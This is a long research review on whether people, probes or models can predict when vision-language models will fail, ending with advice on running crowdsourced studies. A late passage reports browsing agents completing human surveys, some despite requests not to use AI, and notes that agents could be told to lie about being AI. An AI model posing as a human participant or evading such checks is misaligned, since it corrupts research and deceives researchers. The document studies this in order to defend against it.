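This bears on the informal finding that people's skill at predicting Vicki carried over to another model. Someone who knows where one of these small models fails would have a head start in predicting the next one's errors, but would still have to learn about half of them. People also may not notice the patterns the models share. Workers needed feedback to learn how Vicki tends to answer, and nobody seems to have given people similar practice with a current vision-language model.

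### What do people conclude from one answer?

Most people who use an AI system today have seen it get something right or wrong, whereas the newcomers to Vicki had never seen it answer a question. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) is the fullest study of what people conclude from seeing such answers, though it covers large language models answering text questions.

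Participants on Prolific first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks. These ranged from school and professional subjects to puzzles chosen because they were difficult for language models.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to find pairs that would change it, and used more of those as the survey went on. By the end, BERT ranked a pair that changed people's estimates above one that didn't 81% of the time. A method that used only whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time. People's inferences thus depend on what the questions are about, and are regular enough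 for a program to predict.

BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to revise their beliefs about a model after a wrong answer than after a right one. Across 10,000 random question pairs, the average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would do little to raise people's confidence in the model's knowledge of chemistry, but a wrong answer would be more likely to change it.

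### How can a more capable model do worse?

If people choose which questions to give a model, its success rate depends on their choices as well as on its abilities. Let t(x) be 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if not, and let h(x) be the share of people's questions that are x. The success rate in use is then

Σ h(x) t(x).

A better model is more likely to answer some questions correctly, but people may also give it questions they would not have given a worse one.

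Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The first can do only arithmetic, and the second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who understands the first model gives it only arithmetic, and it is always right. The same user sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable problems. The second model is right only two-thirds of the time, although it can answer everything the first can and more.

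It is harder to establish whether this happens with real models. The researchers used BERT to estimate b, how strongly people believed that a model would answer a question correctly, and compared b with the answers of eight models. They gave b points for each right answer and α(1 − b) for each wrong one, where α sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. They divided the total by the highest possible score. A person with a given α should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50% and α = 99 to one of 99%.

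| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the highest score at the 50% threshold and the lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads them to use the models too widely when mistakes have serious consequences.

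The scores of 0.379 and 0.392 support the narrower conclusion that people would have given wrong answers from both GPT-4 and Alpaca a slightly better than 60% chance of being right. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, so the score is almost exactly the average of 1 − b over the questions a model got wrong. The two scores differ by little more than one percentage point, and the estimate is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions.

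Dividing by the highest possible score also removes the benefit of making fewer errors. Suppose one model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and another gets 60 wrong, and people trust 65% of the first model's wrong answers and 61% of the second's. They would act on 13 wrong answers from the first and about 37 from the second, yet the first would score lower at the 99% threshold. The study shows that a better model can do worse in use and that people trusted wrong answers from weak and strong models at nearly the same rate, but not that people who used GPT-4 for important work would have made more mistakes than people who used Alpaca.

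All eight models are now obsolete, but the way people generalise may have changed less than the models. The study's examples of misplaced trust are still instructive. In one, Llama-2 correctly tracked who was playing which position in a football team as the players swapped places, then failed on an almost identical problem. A person who had seen the first answer would have had good reason to expect the second to be right.

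Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared people's ratings of difficulty with the errors of successive language models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models failed more often on questions that people rated as harder, but even the larger models had no range of easy questions without errors. They also declined fewer questions than earlier models and more often gave plausible wrong answers, which people checking them often accepted. These models are also no longer current, and accepting a wrong answer after seeing it is a different mistake from failing to predict an error.

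### Do general beliefs get in the way?

Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, tested how much people's general opinion of an AI system shapes their judgment of particular items. Their 240 participants, US residents recruited through Prolific, saw a person's age, education, occupation and working hours. They then chose whether to judge for themselves if that person earned more than $50,000 a year or leave the decision to the AI. The AI was a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of tests, and it was right 77% of the time.

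Participants first rated the AI's general ability. They then rated how well suited it was to each of 12 cases, without seeing its answers or getting any feedback. This task resembles failure prediction, although the system was far simpler than a vision-language model and the cases had no images.

General opinions did carry over to individual cases. Among participants who got no further information, those whose general rating was 10 points higher rated the AI about 5 points higher on the cases. On average, these participants also rated the AI 9.8 points higher on the cases than in general, which Spitzer and Holstein call "AI optimism".

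The term is easy to misread because it describes the gap between people's ratings and their own earlier opinion, not between their ratings and the AI's accuracy. The average rating for individual cases was between 68% and 75% in all four groups, slightly below the AI's accuracy. If a rating of 70% means an expected success rate of 70%, these people were not too optimistic, unlike the newcomers to Vicki. Part of the gap could come from the scales, since participants gave their general opinion on a seven-point scale and rated the cases on a slider. But they rated their own ability on the same two scales, and that gap was close to zero.

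The small differences between a participant's ratings of the AI on different cases matter more for predicting failures. These ratings typically varied by only 8.4 points (one standard deviation) across the 12 cases, compared with 11.6 points for participants' ratings of their own ability. Someone who gives nearly every case the same rating can't identify the ones the AI will get wrong. Participants tended to hand over the cases on which they rated the AI more highly, but this had no statistically significant effect on how often the final answer was right (p = 0.073).

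Information about the AI's accuracy on different kinds of people reduced the gap from 9.8 points to 3, which was no longer significantly different from zero. But the gap was 8.5 points in a group that also got charts about the income data, so the benefit of telling people where a system does well may depend on what else they have to take in.

### Why did scientists' ratings work better?

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence. The test has 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Fifteen language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered between 14% and 26% of them correctly. Scientists in the relevant fields answered about 20% correctly and rated each question from 1 to 5 for difficulty and for feasibility, meaning how possible it was to predict the outcome without doing the experiment.

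The scientists' ratings predicted their own accuracy well. They correctly answered about 5% of the questions they considered impossible to answer without the experiment, and about 80% of those they considered very feasible. The models were also more accurate on questions the scientists rated as easier or more feasible. The models' own ratings of the same questions predicted their accuracy poorly.

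The scientists judged whether the outcome could be worked out from what was already known, without trying to predict the models' errors. This turned out to matter for the models as well, because an outcome that follows from established principles is easier to predict for any person or language model that knows them. The scientists therefore needed expertise in a field such as chemistry, but not in AI. Participants in the income experiment had neither kind of expertise, and rated their familiarity with the task at only 2.5 out of 6.

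The difficulty of the questions probably matters at least as much as expertise. The scientists' questions ranged from nearly impossible to fairly easy, so their ratings could vary widely from question to question. Most ratings of the easy questions put to Vicki would have been near one end of the scale.

Rating questions is also easier to do well at than yes-or-no prediction. Suppose a model correctly answers 35 of 100 questions that experts rate as feasible and 10 of 100 that they rate as infeasible. The ratings clearly track its accuracy. But someone who used them to predict success on the feasible questions and failure on the others would be right only 62.5% of the time. Predicting failure every time would score 77.5%, because the model is usually wrong even on the feasible questions. In balanced accuracy, the predictions based on ratings would still score 68%, well above the 50% expected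 by chance. So part of the contrast with Vicki comes from how the studies measured success, but the newcomers' balanced accuracy of 54% was low even on this fairer measure.

If this explanation is right, an experienced birdwatcher could probably sort photographs by how likely a present-day system is to misidentify the bird, because a blurred juvenile gull is hard for both to identify. The birdwatcher would have much less basis for predicting whether the system can count five gulls on a clear day.

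## Can a machine predict the same errors better?

One program predicted Vicki's failures more accurately than people who had practised, but its input revealed Vicki's answer. The only program that had the same information as people was less accurate than practised people and about as accurate as newcomers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran these programs in 2018 on the practice experiment's 350 test items, which consisted of 50 images for each of seven questions.

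| Predictor | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting "correct" | None | 58.29% |
| Cut-off | Probability of Vicki's top answer | 60% |
| Network | Vicki's five highest probabilities, without the answers | 61.43% |
| People without feedback | Image and question | 62.66% |
| Network | Image and question | 65% |
| Network | Question and Grad-CAM heat map | 73.14% |
| People with feedback | Image and question | 75.75% |
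| Network | All 1,000 of Vicki's probabilities | 81% |

The simplest program predicts success if the probability of Vicki's top answer is above a fixed level. A variant applies the cut-off to the entropy of all 1,000 probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when many answers share it. Both versions were right on 60% of the items, only six more of the 350 than always predicting "correct". Vicki's confidence was a poor warning sign, perhaps because Vicki could be just as confident in a habitual answer when it was wrong.

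The network with the highest score received all 1,000 probabilities in a fixed order, so it could identify Vicki's answer from the position of the largest one. It could also infer the type of question. For example, if "yes" and "no" have almost all the probability, the question must be a yes/no question, the type Vicki answers best. The network that received the five highest probabilities without the answers they belonged to scored almost 20 points lower. Workers never saw Vicki's answer, so the best network scored its 81% on an easier task than theirs.

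### Same information, different preparation

The network with the same information as people received the image as the output of an image-recognition network. It received the question as the average of the lists of numbers that represent its words, which discards word order. People had an advantage because they could answer the question themselves, while the network's input did not include the right answer.

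The network learned from about 80,000 examples, 66% of the dataset's validation questions, while each worker who received feedback had 50. But the network's examples covered the whole dataset, and each worker practised on the one question they would be tested on. The researchers required only that each of the seven questions appear more than 100 times in the validation data, so the network may have learned from as few as about 70 examples of some of them.

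The test items came from the same validation data, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not say whether they removed them before training. If they didn't, the networks had already seen about two-thirds of the test items with the right outcomes, and their scores are probably too high. With 350 items, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the network's small lead over people without feedback could be due to chance. The researchers say they report the machine results only to put human performance in perspective, and they draw no conclusion about whether people or machines are more capable.

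The network's 65% is weak evidence that practised workers learned more than how often Vicki gets their question right. The network could tell the seven questions apart by their words, and it had many examples to learn from. If predicting the more common outcome for each question were enough to score 73%, the network should have come close to that. Its lower score suggests that the workers also learned something about the images. The evidence is weak because a network trained on the whole dataset may not have learned the success rates of these seven questions well.

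### Predicting today's models from the question

Recent studies mostly report AUROC, the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen error as riskier than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, however often the system errs. If people's impressions of difficulty follow bell curves, the newcomers to Vicki would score about 0.57. Workers with feedback would score about 0.84 if they were equally accurate on Vicki's errors and its correct answers.

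*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* describes the closest recent equivalent of the 2018 image-and-question network. The researchers gave each image and question to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model. They then trained a small network to predict whether a different model would fail, using 2,560 numbers from Qwen's last layer and 22 measures of Qwen's uncertainty, such as its stated confidence. The network received no output from the model whose failures it predicted. Its AUROC was 0.79 for both GPT-5 Nano and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

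This method partly predicts one model's failures from how hard the question is for another model. People who judge by how hard a question is for them do something similar, but their own difficulty predicts the model's errors less well, because small vision-language models make many of the same errors as one another.

Even a predictor with an AUROC of about 0.8 can raise many false flags. At the cut-off that best balanced errors caught against false flags, the predictor caught 67% of GPT-5 Nano's errors, but only 25% of its flags were right. For Gemini and Claude, 36% and 41% of the flags were right. Since fewer than half of the flags were right for each model, always predicting success would have been right more often.

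The researchers also predicted which of 12 types of error a model would make, such as miscounting, misreading text or confusing spatial relations. GPT-5 had labelled the actual errors. The predictor's first choice was right for 50–66% of errors, and one of its first two choices was right for 73–78%. It did worse on some types than others, so for GPT-5 Nano its first choice was right for 66% of errors overall but only 31% when every type counted equally.

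Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, measured how much a predictor improves when given the answer, though only for text questions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, on records of which questions eight models had answered correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. The table shows how well the trained predictor judged whether one of the eight, Llama 3.1-8B, had answered correctly.

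| Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 72.0% | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 78.9% | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 82.0% | 0.890 |

Predictors that see the answer therefore have a large advantage, partly because they may be able to answer the question correctly themselves. Training on other models' records also helped. A predictor trained only on Llama's own record scored 70.4% from the question alone, with an AUROC of 0.735.

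### Predicting from the model's internal states

A vision-language model processes the image and question before it produces the first word of its answer. Researchers with access to the model can record its internal states at that point and train a small network, called a probe, to predict from them whether the answer will be wrong. The probe uses information that people can't see when they make the same prediction.

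In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether eight models' answers to 10,000 image questions would contain hallucinations, defined broadly enough to include factual mistakes and misread objects. The average AUROC was 0.87 when the probe used the model's last layer at the end of the question, but 0.69 when it used only the model's initial description of the image.

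Two-thirds of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so the results may not carry over to open questions. The averages also hide large differences between types of question. The AUROC was 0.86 for questions about attributes such as colour, 0.69 for questions about knowledge and identity, and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for questions about time and video. The models got 47% of that last group wrong, their highest error rate, so the probes failed on the questions where people would most need a warning.

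However, it is possible to predict to some extent whether a model will answer a knowledge question correctly. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions such as where the insect in a photograph is native. When a model recognised the subject of the photograph, they predicted whether it would answer correctly. Their measure, PR-AUC, is roughly the share of predicted successes that come true, averaged over different cut-offs. Random predictions scored 29.6 out of 100, and probes on the model's internal states before the answer scored 62.7.

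The best method that used signals from the answer as the model produced it scored only 56.2. This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' finding that seeing the answer helps, because the signals reflect how the model produced its answer, not whether the answer is true. Vo and colleagues had much less success predicting why a model would fail. Their probes barely distinguished facts the model didn't know from facts it could state once the question named the subject, scoring 53.5 compared with 49.8 for random predictions.

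A model's errors may become harder to predict before it answers as it reasons for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested this on text mathematics problems with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort. Raising the effort from low to high increased the model's success rate from 86.6% to 92.0% but reduced the AUROC of a simple linear probe from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so much of the information remained, in a form the linear probe couldn't use.

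A probe can also succeed by using something as simple as the length of the prompt. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's code would pass its tests. The researchers therefore removed the linear effect of length from the internal states before testing a probe on them.

Some higher scores come from methods that don't predict in advance. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.95 on mathematics for a small language model. The method uses the model's internal states both while it processes the question and while it writes its response, so the score is not comparable with those of people who never see an answer.

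### Do models know when they will fail?

One can also ask a model whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every language model tested was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve. After seeing examples of their own failures, some models, but not all, became less overconfident and made better decisions about which tasks to attempt.

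In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks before starting them. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2, the best calibrated model, overestimated its success rate by an average of 13 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell. The newcomers to Vicki were too optimistic by about 14 points, similar to GLM-5.2, though on a very different task.

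A model doesn't seem to predict its own errors better than another model can, either. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's yes-or-no predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's were right 78.2% of the time. Neither did better than always predicting success, which would have scored about 78.3%, Llama's own accuracy on MMLU. But both models had an AUROC of about 0.75, so they could still rank questions by the risk of error.

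### What could a person add?

A person may notice that a question is ambiguous, or that the answer key might omit a defensible answer. On easy questions, a person also knows the right answer. This was a clear advantage over the 2018 network, but it matters less against a predictor built on a vision-language model, which can attempt the question itself.

A person's sense of how hard a question is may add little to a machine's prediction. Lugoloobi and colleagues used mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, and their probes predicted failures better than the ratings did at every level of reasoning effort. A probe could also recover these difficulty ratings from the model's internal states, with correlations of 0.83–0.87, so a predictor with access to those states can already take human difficulty into account.

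How much a person improves a predictor depends on how accurate the person is and whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose the scores of each follow bell curves, and let d be the distance between the centres for errors and correct answers, in standard deviations. If the two scores are unrelated once the outcome is known, the best combination has

d = √(d₁² + d₂²),

and its AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A predictor with an AUROC of 0.80 has a d of 1.19. Adding a newcomer with a d of 0.27 would raise the AUROC only to 0.81. Adding a practised person with an AUROC of 0.84 would raise it to 0.90, or to 0.86 if the person's scores and the predictor's had a correlation of 0.5. Even the lower figure is generous, because the practised workers had to learn about only one question.

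None of these studies combined a person's predictions of failure with a program's. The closest is Ray and colleagues' experiment with error maps, but people saw only the maps and not the second network's prediction, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have improved on that prediction.

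## How should such an experiment be run on a crowdsourcing platform?

A new experiment would need more workers, more questions and a cleaner answer key than the 2017 and 2018 studies had, and a way to stop workers from using an AI system to do the task. Money is the smallest obstacle. Chandrasekaran and colleagues paid the 280 workers in their 2018 study an average of $3 plus a 44-cent bonus. That comes to $963 before platform fees, or 3.4 cents for each of 28,000 responses.

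Researchers can no longer repeat the experiment on Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). A new study would have to recruit elsewhere, for example on Prolific. It would also need its own group without feedback, because a difference from the 2017 scores could come from the change of participants.

### Which items should people judge?

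Researchers can draw items at random from the questions people ask, choose them so that the system is right on exactly half, or pick ones they expect to mislead people. Chandrasekaran and colleagues drew images at random for each question, which shows how well people would do on the system's ordinary mix of successes and errors. Random sampling worked for Vicki, which made about 21 errors on each worker's 50 test items. With a system that is right 95% of the time, each worker would see two or three errors, and about one worker in 13 would see none.

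A balanced set provides as much evidence about errors as about correct answers. The balance should hold within each question, not just overall, so that workers can't raise their scores merely by knowing that the system is bad at counting. A score reliably above 50% would then mean that workers can tell where the system fails, not only how often.

A balanced set, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, misrepresents how often the system fails. Workers who get feedback will learn that it fails half the time, so their optimism is no longer very informative. Researchers also have to use the system's real error rate to recalculate the share of predicted errors that are actual errors. Collecting enough errors is harder too. If the system is 95% accurate, finding 50 errors for practice and test takes about 1,000 images per question, each with a known correct answer.

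Adversarial items, like the photographs in Nartker and colleagues' experiments, are useful for testing a particular idea about what people overlook, but not for measuring their general skill. Selecting for errors also over-represents items whose answer key is wrong.

### Should workers know how often the system is right?

If workers don't know how often the system is right overall, their score reflects both their general opinion of the system and their ability to pick out its errors. Telling them this base rate helps to separate the two, though it may not raise their raw accuracy.

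The newcomers in 2017 flagged 24.5% of Vicki's answers as wrong, but 38.5% were wrong. Suppose they had known Vicki's error rate and flagged 38.5%, with the same weak sense of which answers were risky. If their impressions of difficulty follow bell curves, they would have caught about 45% of the errors instead of 30%, but would also have flagged 35% of the correct answers instead of 21%. Their balanced accuracy would have risen from 54% to 55%, and their raw accuracy would have fallen from 59.9% to about 57.5%.

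It makes sense to first ask workers how many of 100 such questions they expect the system to get right, which measures their optimism directly, and then tell them the true number. The practice experiment lacked a third group that learns the system's success rate on the group's question but gets no feedback on individual images. If that group did as well as the group with feedback, knowing the rate would be enough to explain the gain.

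### Buttons or probabilities?

If workers can only choose between two buttons, "right" and "wrong", a worker who is 55% sure that the system will be right gives the same response as one who is 95% sure. Asking for a probability records that difference. A common way to score the answers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A worker who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the system is right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is wrong.

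Workers get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a worker believes the AI has an 80% chance of answering correctly, reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while reporting 100% gives 0.20 (lower is better).

Like raw accuracy, the Brier score depends on the base rate. Answering 58.29% to every item in the practice experiment would have scored 0.243, while answering 95% to every item for a system that is right 95% of the time would score 0.0475. Researchers should therefore compare workers' scores with the score from always answering the base rate. They can also use the same probabilities to calculate AUROC, which does not depend on the base rate.

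Probabilities are harder for people to give, and participants may give nearly the same number every time, as Spitzer and Holstein's tended to. A short scale from "surely wrong" to "surely right" would be easier to use. Researchers could still compute an AUROC from it, but they could compute a Brier score only if each step stood for a stated probability.

### Pay, time and one task per worker

The 2018 bonus was a weak incentive because it was proportional to a worker's score. If a score of 62.66% earned the average bonus of 44 cents, a score of 75.75% would have earned 53 cents, only 9 cents more. Anthis and colleagues paid 10 cents per correct prediction, and at that rate the same improvement over 50 test items would have earned about 65 cents more.

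However, a larger bonus for raw accuracy could do harm, because it can reward people for never predicting an error. For a system that is right 80% of the time, researchers could instead pay workers 1 cent for each success they correctly predict and 4 cents for each error. Over 100 items, always predicting success and always predicting an error would then both earn 80 cents, and workers would earn more on average by predicting an error whenever its chance was above 20%. These payments reward balanced accuracy, but workers could use them to infer the base rate. Showing equal numbers of successes and errors, with equal payments for predicting each, avoids this problem.

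Sessions of 100 items took an average of 10.1 minutes for failure prediction and 24.5 minutes for knowledge prediction. If average pay per session was the same for both tasks, workers earned about $20 an hour on failure prediction and $8 an hour on knowledge prediction. That gap could attract different people to the two tasks, so researchers should set pay for each task by its expected length.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues let each worker do only one task, since anyone who had practised with Vicki would have carried that knowledge into another condition. This rule is worth keeping, but it means every condition needs new people. A small share of workers completes most of the tasks on crowdsourcing platforms, so recruitment slows once those workers have taken part. The long sessions narrowed the pool further.

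Limiting each account to one task also doesn't guarantee that each person does only one. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They found that 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordinated participation, while none of the Prolific participants did. If the experiment uses a current AI system, researchers would also have to ask participants about previous use, because many will already know the system.

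### When the answer key is at fault

One worker who practised on images of umbrellas asked whether umbrellas of several colours were "automatically marked wrong", since the system, Vicki, could name only one colour. The marking matters because workers score well only if they predict how Vicki's answer compares with the answer key, and for many visual questions people don't agree on the correct answer.

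Gurari and Grauman (2016), in *Visual Question*, measured how often people agree on answers in the dataset used in the Vicki experiments. Ten people answered each of its 369,861 questions about photographs, and at least nine of them gave the same answer for only 51.6% of the questions.

| Type of answer | Share of questions | At least nine of ten people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 38% | 74% |
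| Number | 12% | 49% |
| Other | 50% | 35% |

Some disagreements come from careless answers or a lack of expertise. Others come from unclear questions or pictures, matters of taste, synonyms, or different levels of detail. When ten people were asked "Why is the woman's head blurry?", their answers included "photoshop", "ghost" and "to block face".

On 5.3% of the questions about photographs, no answer reached the three matches that the 2017 study required, so any answer would count as an error. If the 1,000 pairs in the first experiment were typical in this respect, about one in seven of Vicki's errors was unavoidable. The share would be smaller if the frequent questions in that experiment were clearer than average, as they may have been. The share grows as systems improve, and for a system marked wrong on 10% of items, the same 5.3 points would be more than half of its apparent errors.

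The three-match rule can also make a wrong answer nearly impossible. If six people answer "yes" to "Does this picture look scary?" and four answer "no", both answers count as right. A worker who notices that the question is subjective might flag it and lose the point.

*Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (Lan, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) used people's confidence in their own answers as another sign that a question might cause trouble. In a later version of the dataset, the people who supplied the answers also answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked if they were confident. The researchers turned these replies into scores and used them to divide 3,248 questions into three equal groups. BEiT3, which they describe as the strongest model for the task, scored 92.1% where people were most certain, 84.5% in the middle group and 75.9% where they were least certain. About half of the marks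 it lost were therefore on the least certain third of the questions.

Some of those questions probably have poor answer keys and are also hard for the model, and accuracy alone can't separate the two problems. A worker who predicts failure whenever a question looks debatable may therefore beat chance without knowing anything about the system.

The best remedy is to have several independent judges look at the image and decide whether the system's answer is acceptable. This allows for answers that use synonyms or differ in their level of detail, and each judge makes only one decision per item. Researchers can then report results separately for items on which the judges disagree. With a third button for "there is no clear right answer", researchers could also tell when workers flag an item because of the question rather than the system.

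Keeping only the questions with near-unanimous answers is cheaper, but it changes the mix of question types. Based on Gurari and Grauman's figures, the share of yes/no questions would rise from 38% to about 55%. Researchers who filter this way should sample each type separately to restore the original proportions.

### How many workers are enough?

In the 2017 version of the practice experiment, each condition had 14 workers with 50 test items each. The paper mentions 28 workers for the comparison with and without feedback, but its total of 415 participants adds up only if there were 56, or 14 for each combination of task and condition. The 2018 version does not state its group sizes, but it repeats the 2017 scores, so the groups were presumably the same. If the team tried all three kinds of explanation in all three arrangements for both tasks, the 280 workers were split into 22 groups averaging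 about 13 each.

Each condition produced 14 × 50 = 700 predictions. If all of these were independent, the standard error of the difference between the groups with and without feedback would be

√(0.6266 × 0.3734 / 700 + 0.7575 × 0.2425 / 700) = 0.0244,

or 2.44 percentage points. The gain of 13.09 points would then be about 5.4 standard errors.

But predictions by one person are not independent, because some people are better at the task, and here some also had an easier question. If any two predictions by the same worker have a correlation of ρ, and each worker makes m predictions, the variance grows by a factor of

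1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 50 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The standard error rises to 4.5 points, and the gain is then only 2.9 standard errors. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the 700 predictions in each group were independent.

The value of 0.05 is an assumption. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points in workers' true accuracies. The next table shows how much the results depend on it. The last two columns compare a group that gets feedback with a group that gets feedback and an explanation. They give the 95% margin of error with 14 workers per group, and the number of workers per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit of 5 points.

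| Correlation | Variance factor | Gain from feedback, in standard errors | Margin with 14 workers | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.4 | 4.5 points | 22 |
| 0.02 | 1.98 | 3.8 | 6.3 points | 43 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 2.9 | 8.3 points | 74 |
| 0.10 | 5.90 | 2.2 | 10.9 points | 126 |

At a correlation of 0.05, the margin is about 8 points, so the finding of no benefit from explanations doesn't rule out a modest one. Two groups of 74 workers would cost about $510 at the 2018 rates. Detecting a benefit of 3 points, about what Ray and colleagues reported for error maps, would take about 210 workers per group.

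Lengthening sessions adds much less information than recruiting more people. At the same correlation, 50 predictions by one worker carry as much information as 14.5 independent ones, and 100 carry as much as 16.8. One worker's predictions never carry more information than 20 independent ones, however long the session.

The experiment would also need more than seven questions. If the true gain from feedback varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over seven questions estimates the gain for questions in general with a standard error of at least 3.8 points, however many people take part. With 74 workers per group, researchers could cover 37 questions by assigning two workers from each group to each question.

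### When the worker uses an AI system

Participants who secretly use AI could inflate the measured human accuracy, because an AI might predict another AI's failures better than they would. The predictor in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* had an AUROC of about 0.8, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 72% if its scores follow bell curves. If a fifth of the newcomers to Vicki had secretly relied on a predictor that good, the group's average would have risen from 54% to about 58%, nearly doubling its advantage over chance. Removing the lowest scorers, a common quality check, would make the inflation worse by keeping the AI's responses and discarding some honest ones.

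An ordinary chatbot may predict whether an AI system will answer correctly less well than a program trained to do so. Language models tend to overestimate their own accuracy, and if a chatbot overestimates another model's accuracy as much, participants who submit its predictions as their own will make people look too optimistic. Researchers can't know in advance which way the results will be wrong.

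If the system they are supposed to predict is public, workers may give it the image and the question to see the hidden answer. They then only need to check that answer against the image for failure prediction, or copy it for knowledge prediction. Researchers can make this harder by withholding the system's name or by testing a version that the public cannot use.

Estimates of how many participants use AI vary widely. In their July and August 2025 survey about drones, Xu and Malkin suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, though they could not confirm individual cases. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Many people copy and paste for other reasons, so this figure is closer to an upper limit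 on AI use.

Both figures depend on text that people copy or paste, and a task with two buttons involves none. Xu and Malkin's other results suggest that careless clicking may be as serious a problem in such a task. Of the participants they suspected of using AI, 67.4% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, although current chatbots answered it correctly. The researchers think these participants may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest. If a fifth of each group in the practice experiment had clicked at random, a true gain of 13 points from feedback would have appeared as about 10.

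Browsing agents, AI systems that operate a web browser on their own, can complete a whole study without the participant. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed attention checks to catch inattentive people, not systems that reliably follow complex instructions. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents attempt their survey. Gemini's agent refused every time. Claude's completed 17 of 30 attempts at the ordinary version but none of 30 when the survey included a request not to use AI. Perplexity's completed 21 of 30 at the ordinary version and 7 of 30 with the request.

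It is therefore worth asking people not to use AI, if only because some agents comply. Among people on Prolific, suspected AI use was 8% without the request and zero with it, but with 50 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant. A question at the end about AI use is also easy to add. The agents from Claude and Perplexity admitted to being AI in nearly every survey they completed, though a user could instruct an agent to lie.

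Mouse movements are more useful than pasted text for detecting AI use when the task consists of clicks. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that typing, scrolling and mouse movement reliably separated seven browsing agents from people, while technical details of the browser worked less well. The paper describes this work as part of an "arms race", so the differences may not last. Mouse movements also can't identify a person who asks a chatbot on a phone and then clicks the button, because that person moves the mouse normally.

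A time limit might help stop workers from asking a chatbot. In 2018, workers took about six seconds per item to predict failures, and few people could photograph the screen, ask a chatbot and read its reply in that time. Nobody appears to have tested such a limit in this task, and it would also penalise people who look carefully.

There is less evidence for other precautions. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) required full-screen mode, blocked pasting and tested whether participants had read the AI policy. It filtered out about 30 Prolific workers from each of two studies, but that does not show how many of them would have used AI. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes a visual check that 181 of 182 Prolific respondents passed, in an average of 10.7 seconds. The check is clearly easy for people, but to be useful it must also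 stop AI systems, and it would not prevent a person from passing it and then consulting a chatbot.

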